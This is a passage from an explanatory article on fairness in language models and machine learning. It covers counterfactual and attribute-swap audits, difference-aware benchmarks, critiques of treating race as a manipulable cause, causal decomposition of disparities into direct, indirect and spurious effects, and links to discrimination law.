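Such a constraint might not fix the problem that Demir and colleagues found. A reward model could score warm answers higher for women and lists higher for men and still satisfy the constraint, as long as it predicted both groups' recorded preferences equally well.

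The constraints reduced bias on BBQ. With Gemma-2-2B, the bias score on questions that give too little information to answer fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under demographic parity and to 10.6 under the conditional version. The reward model itself picked among the possible answers in this test, so the results do not show how a chatbot trained with it would behave. A theorem from Choi and colleagues states that a chatbot trained with the constrained reward would be at most slightly less fair than one trained with the unconstrained reward, but it does not guarantee an improvement.

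Activation steering avoids retraining. It changes a network's activations, the numbers computed inside it, as it processes an input. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (November 2026) describes a version that runs the network on a record and its counterfactual and saves one layer's activations for each, a and a′. The difference v = a − a′ serves as a direction associated with race. On new inputs, the method adds a multiple of v to that layer's activations.

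Despite its general title, the paper's two experiments use only tabular data and include no chatbot or image generator. One dataset describes children who may have a urinary tract infection, and the other describes criminal defendants. Both experiments use TabPFN v2, a transformer built for tabular prediction, and treat race as binary.

Steering reduced the effect of race on predictions in seven of eight combinations of steering direction and dataset. The exception was a direction learned from the defendants' data and applied to the same data, which increased the effect by 0.165. On the infection data, a direction derived from flipping only race reduced the effect by 0.154 but lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Directions derived from counterfactuals in which a language model also changed other features reduced the effect less, by 0.018 to 0.088, and lowered accuracy by at most 2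 points.

It is unclear how specifically the method targets race. The researchers chose layer 10 because disabling it reduced the effect of race the most, but the reduction was only 1.6%. A strong push might also make the network less sensitive to its inputs in general, and the paper reports no comparison with a random direction. FairSteer, an earlier method, does steer language models. It trains a classifier to detect signs of bias in the activations and applies a correction when it finds them.

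### When equal answers are wrong

All of these methods need someone to decide when a protected attribute should make no difference. Demir and colleagues developed a policy for this with domain experts, then used a language model to apply it and give each of their pairs one of three labels.

| Label | What a good model does | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | gives the same substance and tone | cooking instructions | 1,737 |
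| Dependent | uses the attribute | notable male or female filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | may do either | advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair of prompts is dependent if, for example, the attribute changes a medical risk or one of the prompts describes something factually impossible. Invariant answers may still differ in names and pronouns.

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably dispute these labels, and they plan to publish the pairs without their rubrics or data splits. In the Medicare question, for example, they count advice about unequal care for Black patients as a failure, but someone who mentions that their grandmother is Black may want that advice. The dataset makes this harder to judge because a language model inserted race or sex into many prompts that had not mentioned either, whereas real users may be more likely to mention race when they think it matters.

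Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected cases where a model should treat groups differently. They classified 32 of the 37 language-model fairness benchmarks they reviewed as wholly or partly based on treating every group the same. To fill the gap, they built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The groups differ in a relevant way in only half of the questions.

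Four of the sets are about facts, including law. In one question, a clothing store bans headwear, and the model must pick which item the store may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model that answers "neither" treats the two alike and gets the law wrong.

The other four sets depend on values. One question is whether a member of the Lakota people or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize. The expected answer is the white American, on the view that profiting from another group's culture is harmful. Another set is based on the view that employers should make a special effort to recruit under-represented groups. Wang and colleagues state these values openly and let users choose which sets to apply. This is sensible,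 since a low score may reflect disagreement with the values rather than ignorance.

Two measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness, score the model's answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with a real difference and 1,000 without one. The model identifies the right difference in A of the first set and wrongly reports a difference in W of the second. Its difference awareness is A/1,000 and its contextual awareness is A/(A + W). Random guessing scores one third on both. A model with A = 600 and W = 200 scores 0.60 and 0.75, so it misses many real differences but is right in three quarters of the cases where it reports one.

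In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1 on established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, and the models became worse at recognising differences between groups in nearly every case. The drop was largest on questions about values, where it may only mean that the model had adopted a different view. The factual questions are stronger evidence of harm, because some models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation changed their answer to neither sex when told to be fair. Questions about religious persecution and asylum were an exception, possibly because the instructions made models more willing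 to say that one group had grounds for asylum.

The opposite instruction, which stressed real differences between groups, raised difference awareness on the questions about values, but models also reported more differences where there were none.

Demir and colleagues tried to teach both kinds of behaviour by training on a mixture of pairs. They applied reward symmetrization or the transformed objective only to invariant pairs, and used the ordinary reward for dependent pairs and for prompts that mention nobody. This worked fairly well in open answers. Ratings on invariant pairs were higher than after ordinary training. Ratings on dependent pairs stayed close to the starting model's, while ordinary training lowered them. On agnostic pairs, both objectives scored higher whether judges looked for equal treatment or for good use of the attribute.

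The multiple-choice results were less encouraging. On 1,819 questions from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the transformed objective preserved accuracy where groups should be treated alike, but it did worse than ordinary training where they differ. The DiscrimEval gap also grew as large as with ordinary training, so the improvement in yes-or-no decisions that training on invariant pairs alone had produced was lost. Restricting the objective to invariant pairs therefore did not fully confine its effects to them.

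## What changes when a name, a word or a face is swapped?

Training or testing on counterfactual pairs makes sense only if the two members of each pair differ in the protected attribute and nothing else that matters. This is hard to arrange with names. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and employers called back applicants with names like Emily and Greg more often than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Many tests of language models copy this design. But an employer who reads "Jamal" may guess at the applicant's upbringing as well as his race, and a language model may also associate the name with both.

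### What a name signals

Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked 4,026 people in the United States to guess a person's race, citizenship, income and education from a name alone, and collected more than 44,000 ratings of 600 names. Respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with white names. They also assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and earned less. Respondents recognised the intended race for 85% of names from their own group, but only 71% of names from other groups.

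A tester can use such ratings to pick Black and white names that suggest similar incomes. This separates race from class, but the chosen names may be unusual for one of the groups. Crabtree and colleagues point out that some researchers will want names that signal both race and class, because the two may work together in real discrimination.

The same swap can also trigger different prejudices in different people. Martiniello and Verhaeghe (2023), in *Different names, different discrimination?*, combined 3,753 tests on the rental market in Flanders, Belgium, with a survey of how 990 people perceived the Moroccan and Polish names used in the tests. Estate agents discriminated more when a name sounded religious, and private landlords when it sounded non-European. Reporting only "ethnic discrimination" would have hidden this difference. The link between perception and discrimination is indirect,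 however, because the survey respondents were not the people who had received the applications.

Language models respond to several features of a name too. All the models tested in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) leaned towards names that were female, older, more popular and more stereotypically white, and swapping one name for another can change all four at once. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four open models judge 30,000 invented college applicants. The models favoured applicants from poorer backgrounds even when academic performance was the same. If such a model also treats a Black name as a sign of poverty, this preference could cancel out a bias against Black applicants, and a name swap would show no difference.

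Cues other than names can also signal a group, but the choice of cue affects the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues for the same groups in 14.8 million requests for advice. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and estimates of bias between groups were unstable. This is partly because some cues lead a model to infer the group more strongly than others, and because cues also bring different wording with them. Indirect cues that people agree on are especially hard to find for race. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of bias that avoids naming groups, leaves out race because annotators did not agree well enough on any of the candidate cues, such as blue eyes for white people.

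A name does not always make a difference. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave language models cases of patients in pain, either stating race and sex or implying them with a name. They suspected that stating race might suppress bias that a name would still reveal. They used two names for each group because with only one, an effect of the group can't be distinguished from an effect of that particular name. In a first study of four models, no difference between patients remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, with either cue. In a second study of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction.

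These results rule out all but small differences in the pain ratings. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first study could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

### Details the prompt leaves out

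Unlike a real job applicant, a person in a prompt has no circumstances beyond those in the text. A language model may fill in the rest, and may fill it in differently after a swap. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models only a person's race and asked for that person's social class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "lower class" 12% of the time for a Black person, 4% for a white person and never for the other groups.

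Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied a different swap, the price of a product. Market researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for customers. Gui and Toubia took 40 supermarket products and set each at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that should not depend on that price. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date.

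The researchers then asked whether the customer would buy. In a survey of 991 people, demand fell steadily as the price rose. The simulated customers, however, bought most at mid-range prices and less at low ones, even when the researchers excluded a price of zero.

The explanation is that the same prompt can be read in two ways. Let D be the price and Y the purchase. The researchers wanted P(Y | do(D)), the chance of a purchase when an experimenter sets the price, where "do" marks an intervention. A model trained on ordinary text may instead estimate P(Y | D), the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be D. In ordinary life, a high price goes with an expensive shop and expensive rivals. If one prompt can stand for two questions with different right answers, no model, however good, can answer both correctly.

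Swapping an applicant's race can similarly change a model's decision by changing the income it infers. Suppose a model approves 60% of the loan applicants it classifies as poor and 80% of the rest, regardless of race. If the form leaves out income and the model classifies 50% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants as poor, it will approve 70% of Black applicants and 74% of white ones. Stating income on the form would remove this gap.

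However, adding details to a prompt can also make the results less realistic. When Gui and Toubia added the competitor's price to a prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola when it cost no more than its rival and never bought it when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. In another experiment, the researchers described each simulated customer with 14 demographic facts and then added psychological measures until there were 30. The predictions first improved and then got worse, probably because a model gives too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. An auditor who adds family income to every job application may face the same problem, and would also be testing the model on applications unlike the ones people send.

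Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price was random. This reduced prediction errors in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. It suits market research but not auditing, because a model told that the applicant's race was randomised may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

An auditor also has less reason to treat the filled-in details as an error. In the loan example, a real Black applicant who submits the form without an income does face a lower chance of approval, and the swap measures that correctly. But it does not show whether the model responded to race or to the poverty it had inferred.

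### Is race separable from everything else?

Some critics think the comparison itself is confused, so better names and fuller prompts would not satisfy them. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes the fullest case for this view in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up, goes about New York as "Mr. White" and gets a newspaper for free.

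Most earlier objections were practical, since nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the problem would remain even if somebody could. An experiment isolates the effect of a treatment only if the treatment leaves the rest of the person unchanged. Most scholars say they hold the social constructionist view that race consists of the social positions and meanings that slavery, segregation, immigration law and much else attached to certain physical traits, rather than the traits themselves. Removing those positions and meanings to find the effect of "race alone" would leave only skin colour or a name. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking for the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay, apart from either country's history, language and institutions.

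Writing equal résumés for a Black applicant and a white applicant is difficult. Suppose both have a high-school diploma. In many American cities, segregation has left Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may take the same diploma to mean less on the Black applicant's résumé. The researcher could have the Black applicant attend a well-known white school, but that makes the applicant unusual. Adding test scores doesn't solve the problem, because they partly reflect the same schools. Whatever researchers choose, they have to know how race works in that place and take a view on what employers may fairly consider.

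Kohler-Hausmann does not conclude that such experiments are worthless. Their results convince people because most of us already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve equal treatment, whatever their race. That is a moral belief, which a difference in outcomes does not establish. If a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, people will disagree about whether the employer discriminated, even if they agree that the man's sex made the difference.

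In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu asks why researchers compare Greg with Jamal and never Katie with Claire. If discrimination were just an irrational reaction to an irrelevant feature, a preference for Katies over Claires would be equally interesting. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because of what the names stand for, so the supposedly irrelevant feature already includes social facts.

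### Jamal's white counterpart

The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness lets everything that race affects change along with race, so it may seem to escape this objection. Hu considers this possibility in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019). In Hu's example, Jamal, a Black student in his third year at a mostly Black high school, has a grade average of 3.7 and does not get a callback from an employer. Judging whether this was fair requires knowing who Jamal would have been if he were white. Hu calls this person Greg and offers three possible versions of him.

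| School of the white counterpart | Grade average | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal's school | 3.7 | none |
| Jamal's school | 3.9 | average gap between Black and white students at that school |
| a mostly white school nearby | 3.82 | average gap between Black and white students nationwide |

Suppose the employer calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.85. The Greg with 3.9 gets a call and the other two Gregs do not, so the verdict depends on which Greg is the right comparison for Jamal. If the cut-off were 3.8, the Greg with 3.82 would also get a call. An attribute swap compares Jamal with the Greg who also has 3.7, so it shows no unfairness at either cut-off.

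Hu argues that causal facts cannot settle the choice, because the school, state and national gaps are all equally real. A defender of causal models could reply that the equations determine the answer, as they did for Bob's income in the tax example. A complete model would show which school a white Jamal would have attended and what grades he would have earned there. But nobody has such a model, and the gaps are only averages over groups.

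Hu also thinks that people first judge an outcome to be unjust, and only then draw a causal diagram in which the offending influences count as unfair. If the adjusted outcomes still look wrong, they revise the diagram. Hu asks what the counterfactual then contributes. This objection seems to go a little too far. People who agree that poor schooling is an unfair influence may still not know how much of a disparity it explains, and a causal model can help them estimate that.

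In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) urge modellers to state which theory of race they are using, and they consider three. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructionists hold that race exists as a product of history and power, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary race in this sense separately from the rest of society. The third theory treats race as a biological trait, which a modeller could switch easily, but this view is scientifically outdated.

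Their second argument concerns sentences such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." On one influential account, this is true if Nora gets in across all the imaginable worlds most like ours in which she is not Latina. But someone has to decide which worlds those are, including whether a non-Latina Nora keeps her neighbourhood, her parents' jobs and her first language, and different answers can make the same sentence true or false. Causal models replace this vague similarity with a graph, but people draw the graph from their own standpoint.

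Kasirzadeh and Smart say the 2017 definition keeps a person's other features the same, but that describes an attribute swap, not the definition. They want modellers to state beforehand what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, what they hold fixed and why, but they do not propose a ban on counterfactuals.

### Changing a cue

Kusner and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2017. They call an intervention on race a "notational shortcut" for many narrower interventions, each of which might be feasible alone, though never all together. One is putting random names on job applications, which changes how employers perceive the applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what they perceive as race.

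Even if we accept this reply, it supports only the name swap. Changing Jamal's perceived race when he applies leaves his school and his 3.7 average the same, so the reply doesn't help us find the white counterpart that the 2017 definition requires.

Kohler-Hausmann also rejects the idea of race as a "bundle of sticks", from which a researcher could pull out one stick and study it. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, the political scientists Wasow and Sen (2025) use the phrase for their approach to designing experiments on race. Kohler-Hausmann objects that each part gets some of its meaning from the others. For example, an address in a poor district may affect a Black applicant differently from a white one, so a researcher cannot learn its effect by studying the address alone.

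Other philosophers defend race as a cause without treating it as biological. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) argues that many constructionist theories allow us to imagine a person with a different race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) treats race as a summary of many lower-level facts, somewhat as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. If they are right, "race caused this" can be a sensible claim, but an employer could not use either argument alone to decide which Greg to compare with Jamal.

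Garg and colleagues cite Kohler-Hausmann and give a simpler answer, that they alter identity words in a text, not the identities of people. Their intervention is clear, since anyone can check that "gay" has become "straight". A milder form of the objection still applies, though, because changing one word can change what the others mean. The shared words in "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" are like the identical skirts on the two applicants. The same problem arises when software gives a man in a photograph a woman's face but leaves him in his suit, even if the edit changes no other features by accident.

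*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* seems to offer the most workable position. Tests of discrimination use ordinary causal reasoning when they change a signal, but whether it counts as a signal of race depends on social facts and on what we think is wrong with discrimination.

A swap can support the claim that a model recommended a lower salary when the name on a particular résumé was Lakisha. To attribute this to race, the tester needs several names and some evidence of what else those names suggest. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses 40 first names for each of eight groups and treats its labels, such as "Black female", as shorthand for signals in names. To call the difference discrimination, the tester must also believe that the applicants deserved the same offer. Most people believe this about hiring. An applicant who loses an interview because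 of her name has a good complaint whether the model's decision depended on her race or on the income it associated with her name.

### Keeping the attribute fixed

One way to avoid the dispute is to leave the attribute unchanged. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) keep a person's race as it is and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another result. Joshua Loftus was also one of the four researchers behind the 2017 definition.

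Bynum and colleagues give the example of an employer who hires everyone from the majority group, but hires other applicants only if their qualification score X is above zero. In the whole population, X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a minority applicant scores −0.5, the usual question is whether the employer would have hired them had they belonged to the majority. Bynum and colleagues instead ask which scores would have got this applicant an offer. Only scores above zero would have, so the applicant needed a score more than 0.5 higher, while a majority applicant with −0.5 would have been hired anyway.

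The calculation begins, as before, by inferring the person's background factors. It then leaves every equation unchanged and looks for other background factors that would have produced an offer. These are called backtracking counterfactuals because they trace a different result back to different starting conditions. An ordinary intervention on race assumes modularity, which means that the equation for race can be changed without disturbing the others. Critics of causal models doubt this assumption most, and the new method does not need it.

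Bynum and colleagues define fairness by comparing the conditions under which members of each group would get a given result. In their example, minority applicants who get an offer have an average score of about 0.8, while majority applicants who get one average 0. The groups therefore do not have equal opportunity.

The method still needs a causal model, so it cannot simply replace word swaps in text. The analyst also has to decide which background conditions could have been different and which of them measure opportunity. In Jamal's case, the employer looks fair if the measure is grades, since every applicant needs the same 3.85, but if the measure is the work behind the grades, Jamal may have needed to do more of it than a white student at a better school.

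## Which causes of a disparity does a swap leave out?

An attribute swap compares Jamal, the Black student with a grade average of 3.7, with a white applicant who has the same average. If a poor school lowered Jamal's grades, the swap cannot detect it, because the white applicant gets the same lowered grades. Other causal methods are designed to measure such losses by dividing the whole difference between two groups' results according to what caused each part.

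### Three routes from group to result

Plečko and Bareinboim's template, the standard fairness model, contains the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and an outcome. The attribute affects the outcome directly and through the mediators. The confounders affect both the mediators and the outcome. They are also associated with the attribute, but the model does not specify why.

Take an invented case in which a model rates job applicants from two groups, 0 and 1. Skill averages 50 in both groups, but nobody observes it directly. The model receives a test score instead:

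score = skill − 10 (if in group 1) + 5 (if from a favoured region)

The 10 points might come from worse schools. The favoured region might offer free coaching for the test. Of the applicants in group 0, 60% grew up there, compared with 20% in group 1. The model then computes

rating = score − 3 (if in group 1).

Group 0's average rating is 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 53. Group 1's is 50 − 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 3 = 38, which is 15 points lower. The score is the mediator, the region is the confounder and the rating is the outcome.

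To account for the 15 points, start with group 0 and turn it into group 1 one step at a time.

| Regions as in | Effect on score as in | Label the model receives | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 53 |
| Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 1 | 50 |
| Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 1 | 40 |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 1 | 38 |

Changing only the label lowers the outcome by 3 points, which is the direct effect. Letting the score change as well lowers it by another 10, the indirect effect. The last 2 points are the spurious effect, which appears because group 1 contains fewer people from the favoured region. Changing a person's group would not produce this effect, because group does not cause region.

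Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, defines each effect as a difference between two averages. Let E[Y(a, M(b)) | g] be the average rating of people who really belong to group g, if the model treated them as members of group a and their scores were what they would have been in group b. Then

direct = E[Y(1, M(0)) | 0] − E[Y(0, M(0)) | 0] = 50 − 53 = −3

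indirect = E[Y(1, M(1)) | 0] − E[Y(1, M(0)) | 0] = 40 − 50 = −10

spurious = E[Y(1, M(1)) | 1] − E[Y(1, M(1)) | 0] = 38 − 40 = −2

and the three add up to −15, because the averages of 50 and 40 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (Plečko measures the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, as +10 and +2, and then subtracts them.)

The parts always add up to the whole, but their sizes can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the model lowered every score in group 1 by 20% instead of by 3 points. Changing the label would then lower an average score of 53 by 10.6 points, but only by 8.6 if the average had already dropped to 43. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, an open-source library from Amazon, averages the two results, which gives 9.6.

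Nobody can observe how the model would have rated group 0's applicants with one thing changed and the rest left alone. But if the standard fairness model is right, an analyst can estimate each average from ordinary data with the formula

E[Y(a, M(b)) | g] = Σ E(Y | a, m, z) P(m | b, z) P(z | g)

where the sum runs over every combination of mediator values m and confounder values z. Each factor can come from a different group. For the average of 50, the analyst combines the ratings given to group 1 with the scores and regions of group 0. This requires less than the counterfactual for a single person, because the analyst needs neither full equations nor any applicant's skill. It does require that no unobserved factor affects, for example, both the score and the rating.

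### What a swap finds

An auditor who changes the group in an applicant's record and keeps the score the same will find that the rating changes by 3 points. Suppose the developer then trains the model on counterfactual pairs until this change disappears and the rating equals the score. The model now satisfies counterfactual invariance, but the groups' average ratings are 53 and 41, so a 12-point gap remains.

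Counterfactual fairness is stricter, because the score has to change along with the group. The developer can satisfy it by adding 10 points to every score in group 1. The rating then equals skill plus 5 for the favoured region, and the groups average 53 and 51, which reduces the gap from 15 points to 2. Those 2 points remain because region is not a descendant of group, so a counterfactually fair rating may depend on it.

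This corrected rating fails a swap test. If the auditor changes the group but keeps the score, the rating changes by 10 points, more than three times as much as the original model's rating does.

The two tests conflict because people with the same record can have different background factors, like the local and the immigrant who both earned 0.9. Kusner and colleagues show this in the supplement to their 2017 paper with the equation X = A + U, in which people with the same X but different A must have different U. Among job applicants from outside the favoured region, someone with a score of 50 has a skill of 60 if they are in group 1 and 50 if they are in group 0. A swap test requires these two applicants to get equal ratings, while counterfactual fairness requires an applicant with a skill of 60 to get the same rating in either group. No rating that rises with the score can meet both requirements.

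A swap can also miss a disparity that the model adds. Suppose a new model ignores the group but adds another 5 points for applicants from the favoured region. The swap shows no gap, yet the difference between the groups grows from 12 points to 14. Garg and colleagues similarly warn that a text classifier may discriminate through other signals associated with a group even if it cannot tell one identity word from another.

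The result of a swap also depends on what the input contains, as in the earlier example of a lender's model that predicts income from race. If the record left out score and region, and the model used the average score of each applicant's group instead, swapping the group would change the rating by the full 15 points.

### Decompositions of real data

Mahajan trained models on two datasets common in fairness research. One model predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. The other predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, using records collected to study COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The table gives the differences between groups in percentage points.

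| Prediction | Groups compared | Difference | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 20.3 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| High income | White men and Black women | 22.1 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 32.6 | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |

Swapping race in the defendants' records would detect roughly the 15.4 points of direct effect, which is less than half the difference. The 10.1 spurious points come from age and gender, which the analysis treats as confounders. In the income data, swapping gender would detect most of the difference between men and women, but a smaller share of the difference between white men and Black women, more of which comes through education and occupation.

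These figures depend on which mediators the analyst includes, because an effect counts as "direct" if it does not run through any of them. For income, the mediators were occupation and years of education. If women in the data worked fewer hours, a model without data on hours could use gender as a substitute, and the analysis would count the effect as direct. The swap would detect it too, since the model would be responding to gender. But neither result would show that employers paid women less for the same work.

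The graphs are as open to dispute here as in the law school example. The income graph has an odd arrow from country of residence to gender, which Mahajan included to reproduce an earlier analysis. The arrow did little harm because the spurious effect was estimated at zero.

### The case against swap studies

Plečko writes that earlier work on text and images usually looks only at counterfactual fairness and does not measure in detail which mechanisms contribute to a disparity. Plečko cites five such studies and says they "fail to model the latent causal process".

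Three of the five fit this description well. Garg and colleagues say that their measure "implicitly defines a simple causal model for text generation", but they do not specify the model. Joo and Kärkkäinen adjust the gender or race of a face and hold other features fixed, without modelling what else gender or race affects. Cheong and colleagues quote the 2017 definition and assume that a causal model is given, but they never specify one, and their edits change only skin tone.

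The other two do propose a causal graph. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, the graph contains the true label, the person's sex and a third attribute, such as hair length, each of which produces part of the picture. The researchers treat hair length as associated with visible signs of sex, such as a beard, but not caused by them, so it resembles region in the job applicant example. However, they assume that no path leads from sex to the true label, so their graph has no counterpart to the 10 points that group 1 loses before the model receives the score. They use the graph to derive an upper limit on the difference in error rates between groups, not to work out how much of that difference each cause accounts for.

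*Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) separates features that the attribute causes from features that are only correlated with it. Its example is a woman who attended a women-only school. If she had been a man, she would have attended a different school, but her year of birth would be the same. A neural network infers separate background factors for the two kinds of feature, changes the attribute and generates the counterfactual record. The method can also generate images.

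Kim and colleagues applied this method to the same kind of census data as Mahajan. They measured the total effect of gender on the chance of a high income, which was 0.194 in the data and 0.183 according to their method. A total effect combines the direct and indirect effects and leaves out the spurious one. For the job applicants, the total effect would be 13 points, which doesn't separate the model's 3 points from the 10 lost earlier. So two of the five studies do model a causal process, contrary to Plečko's description, but Plečko is right that none of the five divides a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects.

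### What swaps are good for

It would be unfair to expect all five studies to have decomposed a disparity. Joo and Kärkkäinen tested commercial image-labelling services without knowing how the companies had trained them. They altered faces because comparing ordinary photographs of men and women cannot separate the effect of gender from that of hairstyle or background. To decompose a disparity, they would also have needed data on mediators and confounders for the people in the photographs, such as their education and where they grew up. Plečko concedes that a person's education may be difficult to convey through an image.

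Garg and colleagues made a similar point about text in 2018. They accepted that methods based on causal graphs are effective where a graph exists, but thought that "most machine learning problems will not fit this mold".

A swap also avoids many of the disputes that arise over causal graphs. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether the region where an applicant grew up is a confounder or a mediator. Their estimates of the indirect and spurious effects will differ, but both will agree that changing the label on a complete record changes the rating by 3 points. Plečko's method does not avoid such disputes because people still have to supply the causal assumptions for each new subject, as the paper acknowledges.

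The 3 points matter because an applicant who would have got a higher rating with the same record and a different label has been treated unequally, whatever the history of the schools. The employer can correct this without knowing that history. A swap test is a good way to find such treatment, and studies that use one have found plenty of it. But passing the test is not evidence that group membership has no influence on the result.

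### Deciding which routes are acceptable

Some of the ways group membership affects a result may be fair. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues discuss the Berkeley admissions case, in which women applied more often to selective departments. They judge the resulting difference in admission rates acceptable if applicants controlled their choice of department. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from certain subjects might disagree.

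They therefore offer a second definition, path-dependent counterfactual fairness. The analyst lists which paths from the attribute to the outcome are unfair. The prediction must stay the same when the attribute changes along those paths, while variables on none of them keep their actual values.

If only the direct path is considered unfair, every other variable keeps its actual value, as in an attribute swap. A model that passes a swap test is therefore counterfactually fair only if one accepts every mediator as fair. Researchers who use swaps rarely say that they are making this judgement.

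For the job applicants, different judgements lead to different ratings.

| Routes accepted as fair | Rating | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | Skill | 0 |
| Region | Score, plus 10 for group 1 | 2 |
| Group's effect on the score | Score, minus 5 for the favoured region | 10 |
| Both of these | Score | 12 |

Accepting only the region gives ordinary counterfactual fairness, and accepting both routes gives the result of training on swaps.

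Two other examples from Kusner and colleagues involve mediators that are harder to accept. In one, a lender predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Repayment depends on having a job, and some applicants have no job because a prejudiced employer turned them away. If a tester changes an applicant's race but leaves them unemployed, the effect of that prejudice stays in the prediction. In the other, a city uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Segregated housing makes neighbourhood depend on race, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. Changing a resident's race while keeping their address would hide both facts.

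Even the distinction between spurious and indirect effects depends on how far back the causal model goes. Kusner and colleagues recommend also protecting the causes of any protected attribute. If race is protected, for instance, the mother's race should be too. Suppose the race of the applicants' grandparents determined both the applicants' race and, through rules about who could live where, the region in which they grew up. Once the grandparents' race is protected, the region becomes a mediator, and counterfactual fairness requires removing the last 2 points as well.

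### Parallels in discrimination law

US employment law makes a similar distinction between direct treatment and unequal results. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as a test, puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Plečko and Bareinboim note that disparate impact mostly covers unintended cases, and that the business necessity defence may still allow an employer to use a factor that is relevant to the business.

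Mahajan matches direct effects to disparate treatment, and indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact. On this reading, the swap measures the 3 points of disparate treatment and leaves out the 12 points of possible disparate impact. The match is only approximate, because a claim of disparate treatment usually depends on why the employer acted, and a model can have a direct effect that its operator doesn't know about.

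Business necessity resembles the choice of acceptable paths. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) uses business necessity to connect two standards that researchers had thought incompatible. Predictions should satisfy demographic parity if no path is necessary to the business, and predictive parity if every path is. Predictive parity means that a given prediction is equally reliable for each group. Most real cases would fall between these two extremes.

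*Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes the disparity in a predicted probability from the disparity added by turning that probability into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a lender gives everyone in one group a 60% chance of repaying and everyone in another group 40%, and approves anyone above 50%. The 20-point difference in estimates becomes a 100-point difference in approval rates. If the causal path behind this difference meets only weak business necessity, the lender may keep the 20-point difference but may not add the other 80 points. Under strong business necessity, the lender may keep the full difference. If the path is not a business necessity, neither the estimates nor the approvals may differ because of it.

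Researchers proposed these definitions, and courts have not adopted them as tests. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, but workers can still sue because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. It prohibits neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rules serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

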